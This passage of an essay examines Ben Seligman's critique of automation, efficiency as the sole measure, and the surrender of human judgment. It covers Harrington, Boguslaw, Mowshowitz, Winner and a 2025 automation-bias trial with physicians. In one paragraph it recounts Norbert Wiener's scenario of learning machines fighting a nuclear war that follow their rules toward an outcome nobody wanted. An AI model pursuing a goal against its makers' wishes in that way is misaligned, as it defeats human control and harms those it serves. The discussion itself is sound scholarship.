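Akst gives the title of this chapter but does not describe its argument, and Stabile does not discuss the chapter. It is therefore unclear what Seligman argued, including whether he doubted that machines could think or only that they should make decisions, and whether he drew on sceptics such as Mortimer Taube, who attacked the idea of thinking machines in a 1961 book.

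Seligman's other writings acknowledge that machines did many things well. According to Stabile's summary, Chapter 4 of the book credits automation with lower costs, greater reliability, better quality control and higher productivity. Two years earlier, in Commentary, he had described with no sign of disbelief how each generation of computers surpassed the last in speed and memory. None of this is an opinion on whether machines can think, since a machine can outperform people at a task without anyone supposing that it thinks, as a numerically controlled lathe can at cutting metal.

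Seligman's best-documented objection, in his 1966 Partisan Review piece, is to arithmetic taking the place of conscience. This objection does not depend on computers being stupid, since a person could accept all four of Newell and Simon's forecasts and still hold that a company should not let a program choose its goals. In the same piece Seligman wrote that the new utopians were "on the verge of making their fantasies come true", which suggests that he took at least some of their technical claims seriously. If the chapter's lost argument was that machines could never do original intellectual work, it has held up less well than the objection about conscience.

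The journalist Burck (1964) had argued the opposite in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, reasoning that if the computer ever surpassed human brainpower, "broadly defined", its judgments would be superior too. This is hard to deny for choices like the order size, because once people have fixed the goal, a better judgment is one that comes closer to it. It is much less obvious for judgments about what the goal should be. Seligman thought that economists needed to know, in a phrase Stabile quotes, "above all where we want to head". Whether greater intelligence would help choose goals depends on whether some goals are better than others, and on whether a machine clever enough to find them would also care about them.

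## Efficiency as the only measure, and the surrender of human judgment

Seligman charged the computer's promoters with having already picked a goal, efficiency, and having stopped noticing that it was a choice. Technocratic rationality is the habit of treating social and moral questions as technical ones and settling them by measured efficiency. Seligman's attack on it comes mainly from pages 119 and 362 of *Most Notorious Victory*, which Stabile quotes, and from a book review in the winter issue of Partisan Review (1966). Put in order, the argument goes like this:

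1. Efficiency counts only what people can measure.
2. Human costs therefore drop out of the sum.
3. By the same measure, people look like unreliable parts.
4. Designers therefore build systems that need less human judgment.
5. The remaining work serves "a single set of values" and loses its meaning for the people who do it.

Steps 3 and 4 rest on a single paragraph of the review.

### The quarrel with Harrington

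In *It's No Accident*, Seligman (1966) reviewed *The Accidental Century* by Michael Harrington, a fellow signer of the Triple Revolution statement. Harrington thought that modern technology, and the change it made in human life, had come about by accident. Seligman admired the book but doubted its thesis.

Seligman's reasons were historical. Before the English industrial revolution, he wrote, European technology had mainly served war, entertainment and miracles. The new technology began in the north of England, among rough men who made cotton goods and were determined to make their own history. They expected change, which helped bring it about, and they deliberately fitted inventions into the factory. Seligman saw an urge to control nature behind all this, for which people were willing to give up some of their humanity.

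Much of this is compatible with Harrington's thesis, because Seligman's history shows that people chose the individual steps but not that anyone chose the outcome. A mill owner can intend to spin cotton cheaply without intending to produce slums or alienated workers, and Harrington could call the slums and alienation accidental.

Seligman then turned to the present in the review, writing that the machine's reason for existing requires "that we think solely of the efficiency of it all", which leaves people unable to respond to what "those who push the buttons" have in store for them. Next, he wrote that arithmetic had been allowed to replace conscience. His grammar leaves it unclear who allowed this, but the previous sentence is about "we", so he probably meant the public at large.

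Seligman's phrase "new breed of utopians" appears in the following paragraph. Boguslaw (1965) had used almost the same name a year earlier in the title of *The New Utopians*, a study of system design and social change. Kuhns, in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan’s quotations*, reprints a 1972 passage in which McLuhan and Barrington Nevitt describe Boguslaw's new utopians as concerned with "people substitutes" and their solutions as increasingly calling for fewer human beings with less responsibility. Seligman does not name Boguslaw in the passage, and "utopian" was a common insult, but he probably took the phrase from Boguslaw's title, given the date and the mention of "systems men". If so, he was agreeing with Boguslaw rather than arguing against him.

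But McLuhan and Nevitt describe designers who want fewer people in the system, while Seligman says that the designers' purpose is "control of others". These aims differ, since a refinery that runs without operators has none to control. A case in Seligman's book helps to connect them. According to Stabile, the book describes how a strike by the oil workers' union at a Gulf Oil refinery failed because supervisors could run the automated plant by themselves. The union got only a promise of 60 days' notice of layoffs. The company had gained power over its workers by needing them less, whether or not the engineers intended this.

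### What drops out of the sum

Efficiency compares output with input, so someone has to decide which outputs and inputs to count. Seligman's "countervailing costs" (p. 119) are the inputs that companies leave out.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine costs a company $20,000 a year and replaces four men who each earn $6,000. The company saves 4 × $6,000 − $20,000 = $4,000 a year, so it installs the machine. Whether the company and the four men are better off taken together depends on what happens to the men:

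| What happens to each man | Loss to the four men | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| Finds an equally good job at once | None | $4,000 gain every year |
| Is out of work for three months, then finds an equally good job | $6,000, in the first year only | $2,000 loss in the first year, then a $4,000 gain every year |
| Moves at once to a job that pays $4,800 | $4,800 every year | $800 loss every year |

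The company's calculation is the same in all three rows. The last row is the case that worried Seligman, whose sixth chapter discusses factory workers forced into lower-paid service jobs. If the company passed its $4,000 on to customers as lower prices, the total would not change.

The losses in the table drop out of the company's calculation because the company does not have to pay them. They can be measured, since all of them are in dollars. Step 2 of Seligman's argument therefore does not follow from step 1, but this also makes part of the problem easier to fix. In his 1960 report on retailing, he had cited a fund that the meat packer Armour & Co. negotiated with its unions to help workers adjust to automation. A fund like this adds some of the missing cost to the company's calculation. By 1966 he had largely given up on such agreements, because they protected workers who were still inside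 the plant and did little for those already outside.

Other costs really are hard to measure. Mowshowitz (1977), a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, discussed both kinds in *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*. One example is a company that moves its scattered factories into one central plant. The company counts the cost of the building, distribution and packaging. It does not count the energy the extra transport uses, the damage from the waste, or the greater harm a breakdown can do when everything depends on one place. Society bears these uncounted costs while the company keeps the profits.

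Mowshowitz thought that these costs could at least be estimated, "however crudely", but that the effect of centralized power on democratic institutions could not. The loss of meaning in work, Seligman's main concern, poses a similar problem. A company can pay a bored clerk more, but the extra pay only measures what it takes to keep the clerk at the desk.

Mowshowitz also doubted that large organizations were efficient even by their own standards. He said that a Ford car cost about a third of an assembly-line worker's yearly wages both in the 1920s and fifty years later, and that the car had not become appreciably better. The claim about quality is hard to believe, since a car of the 1970s was faster, safer and more comfortable than a Model T. Seligman, by contrast, accepted that automation cut costs and raised quality, but objected that people treated this as enough.

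He was not consistent about why they did so. In the review, he blames the ethic of efficiency. On page 119, the motive is closer to vanity. If a machine can make a bolt or a valve without hands, he writes, "that is feat enough". A company that automates for the sake of the feat may well lose money, and a strict accountant would stop it.

### The trouble with unreliable people

The kind of designer Seligman describes wants reliability and finds people unreliable. A credit clerk may be unreliable because she misreads figures when tired, or because she breaks the lending rule for a customer whose business she knows is about to recover. A system that takes the decision away from clerks removes both the errors and the exceptions. Seligman bases his argument on the exceptions and does not mention the errors.

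The errors matter because they also hurt people, such as the customer a careless clerk turns down. Psychologists have compared human predictions with simple formulas since the middle of the twentieth century, and the formulas have done well. Collins, in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, quotes a review of studies comparing clinicians with mechanical prediction. In almost all the studies where the clinicians did better, they had more data than the formula. With the same information, then, clinicians would rarely have predicted better.

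Seligman could have made two replies. One is that people on the spot often do have more data, as a clerk who knows her customer does, and a system that removes her also removes what she knows. The other is that a prediction does not settle what to do. A formula may estimate that a borrower has a 10 percent chance of defaulting, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept that risk, and how many borrowers who would have repaid to refuse for each bad loan avoided. If nobody makes that choice openly, whoever sets the cutoff in the program makes it.

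A company can keep people's judgment, even though it is unreliable, by having a person check what the machine proposes. Collins quotes the advice of Thomas Davenport, who writes about analytics, to take a "look out of the window". Davenport got the idea from an airline pilot who relied heavily on the instruments but still found it essential to scan the sky from time to time. According to the same passage, many people are so fond of their own judgment that they will override the computer too quickly, even when its answer is better.

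People can also make the opposite mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The doctors with sound recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those with the planted errors averaged 73.3 percent.

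The gap was 11.6 points across all six cases, or 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the bad advice did harm only in the three cases that contained it, the gap in those cases was about 23 points. Some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than trust in bad advice, because no group worked without AI. The cases were also on paper, with no patient at risk. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a person who makes the final decision will catch the machine's mistakes, since these doctors were free to ignore the recommendations and had been taught to question them.

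Seligman's one hopeful thought was that human unreliability might be "man's salvation". His examples were that Stalin's Russia had failed to create a new Soviet type of person, and that a reader of *1984* may suspect O'Brien's torture did not completely cleanse Winston Smith's soul. The Soviet example is a good one, but the other is odd because Orwell's novel ends with Winston loving Big Brother. In both examples, people hold out against a power they can recognize as hostile. A doctor reading a plausible recommendation faces no such power and so has less to resist, which is awkward for Seligman's hope.

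### "A single set of values"

On page 362, Seligman writes that work then becomes a mechanical reaction by people "pursuing the dictates of a single set of values" and loses its spontaneity and creativeness. He adds that meaning disappears as work "takes on the character of continuous improvement", and that the people the process uses turn into automatons.

The remark about improvement connects the argument about efficiency to alienation. A craftsman often finds a job more satisfying when it keeps improving, because he decides what counts as better. He may spend an extra hour on a joint that nobody will see. In the work Seligman describes, the standard is set elsewhere and is always more output for less input. A worker who meets the target has only shown that the next target can be higher, and his own idea of a good job has no place in this.

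The account is less convincing for automated work in general. Many jobs, including most on Ford's assembly line, were judged by a single standard long before computers, so automation cannot be the only cause. The studies of automated offices that Seligman cites are at most evidence of strain and illness, and the pace of the work could make a keypunch operator ill even if the values governing that work had not changed.

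Seligman's own position also has a difficulty. On page 361 he calls work the most important human activity because "it provides the standard for judging his worth", which explains why he thought bad work so damaging. But his best answer to automation was a guaranteed income for people who might never work again, and on his own view they would have money but no accepted way of showing their worth. The same chapter mentions that the ancient Greeks found work demeaning, so he knew that societies could judge worth differently. He would have needed our society to change its standard, which is a much bigger reform than a guaranteed income.

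### Who or what makes the decision

This argument mixes three fears: that machines will make the decisions, that their designers will make them through the machines, and that the people in charge will stop questioning the results. These fears need different remedies, so it matters which of them Seligman held.

Norbert Wiener gave the clearest version of the fear that machines will make the decisions. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* describes a 1960 article in which he imagined learning machines programmed to fight a "push-button" nuclear war. Such machines would probably stick to the rules they had been given and pursue a win on points even if it destroyed their own country, an outcome nobody wanted. Seligman came near this fear when he wrote that technology had "a force quite its own", but he was talking about the whole drive of industry since the cotton mills, and he did not describe a computer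 pursuing a goal against its makers' wishes. The Review of Politics headed its review *Man Vs. Computer*, which suits Wiener's fear better than Seligman's.

His texts give far more support to the fear that designers and their employers will decide through the machine. In the Partisan Review piece, Seligman writes that scientists, systems men and "corporate oligarchs" have a purpose, that technology has "enormously enhanced" the capacity of the few to control the many, and that somebody is pushing the buttons. His account of their motives is weak. He says that these people want control of others, and a few lines later that all they seek is reliability. Most engineers would admit to wanting reliability, and it can lead to control without anyone desiring control for its own sake. He offers no evidence for the more sinister claim that they want control.

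The review also expresses the fear that the public will stop asking questions. Mowshowitz described how this happens to managers. He started from Herbert Simon's division of a decision into three stages: noticing that a decision is needed, working out possible solutions, and choosing one. These stages resemble scientific work, in which one observes, forms hypotheses and keeps the best. But a scientist ideally wants the truth for its own sake, while a manager wants knowledge to serve the organization, usually by making a profit. Treating management as a science hides this difference. The organization's goal is "assumed as given and then suppressed", leaving only questions about method.

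Mowshowitz saw the same pattern in politics. At the height of the Vietnam War, he said, officials told Americans that foreign policy was too complex for ordinary citizens to judge, which moved the debate from whether to fight the war to how to fight it. This is a pure example of technocratic rationality operating without computers.

Stabile's objection that Seligman blamed the machine for what its owners did is also about who makes the decisions. The objection fits the passages on work, where Seligman attributes everything to "the process" and mentions no owners. It fits less well with the review, which refers to corporate oligarchs, or with the book's opening chapter, in which businessmen use machines to depend less on craftsmen. Stabile himself concludes that Seligman did not support capitalism, because innovation that ignored harm to people was based on decisions about money.

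Harrington's alternative, as Seligman summarizes it, was for society to own technology and its products collectively, protect the individual's free choice, and plan so that power served humane values. Efficiency would then be a means to goals that people had chosen democratically. Seligman, though an ally, said only that the scheme was "not unreasonable". The plan could work if the trouble comes from the people who control technology, but if technology has a force of its own, new owners will have to obey it too. Seligman never settled which he believed, so he could neither endorse the plan nor reject it.

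His own example of Stalin's Russia shows that collective ownership is not enough, since the Soviet state owned the factories and still tried to remake people to suit its plans. Harrington's condition about free choice is therefore essential, but it is also the difficult part. Mowshowitz allowed that computers could in principle support very different kinds of organization, but he thought it "purely wishful thinking" to suppose that people could use them to share power as easily as managers were using them to concentrate it. He did not consider computers neutral, because he saw them as an extension of the tools of bureaucracy, embedded in its ideology.

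In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner doubted that people choose goals and then look for tools. He used the term "reverse adaptation" for cases in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. A company that can easily count the calls its clerks answer, for example, may come to define good service as answering many calls. The result is the one Seligman described, arithmetic replacing conscience, but it doesn't require utopians who want to control others, because the available measure gradually takes the place of the goal.

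Winner also made this complaint about scholars who study technology. He called much of their research a "triumph of instrumentation" that skilfully correlated a machine with social changes but did not address what anyone should do. Such studies typically ended by saying that the technology could do great good or great evil and that it was now up to mankind to decide, to which Winner responded, "Poor mankind".

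In his later book *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner observed that public debates about technology usually considered only efficiency and risk thoroughly. The addition of risk is a small success for critics like Seligman, because injuries and pollution are harms to people that had once been easy to leave out. But these harms were discussed in a form that engineers and economists could calculate, and it remained much harder to raise the question of whether a job was worth doing.
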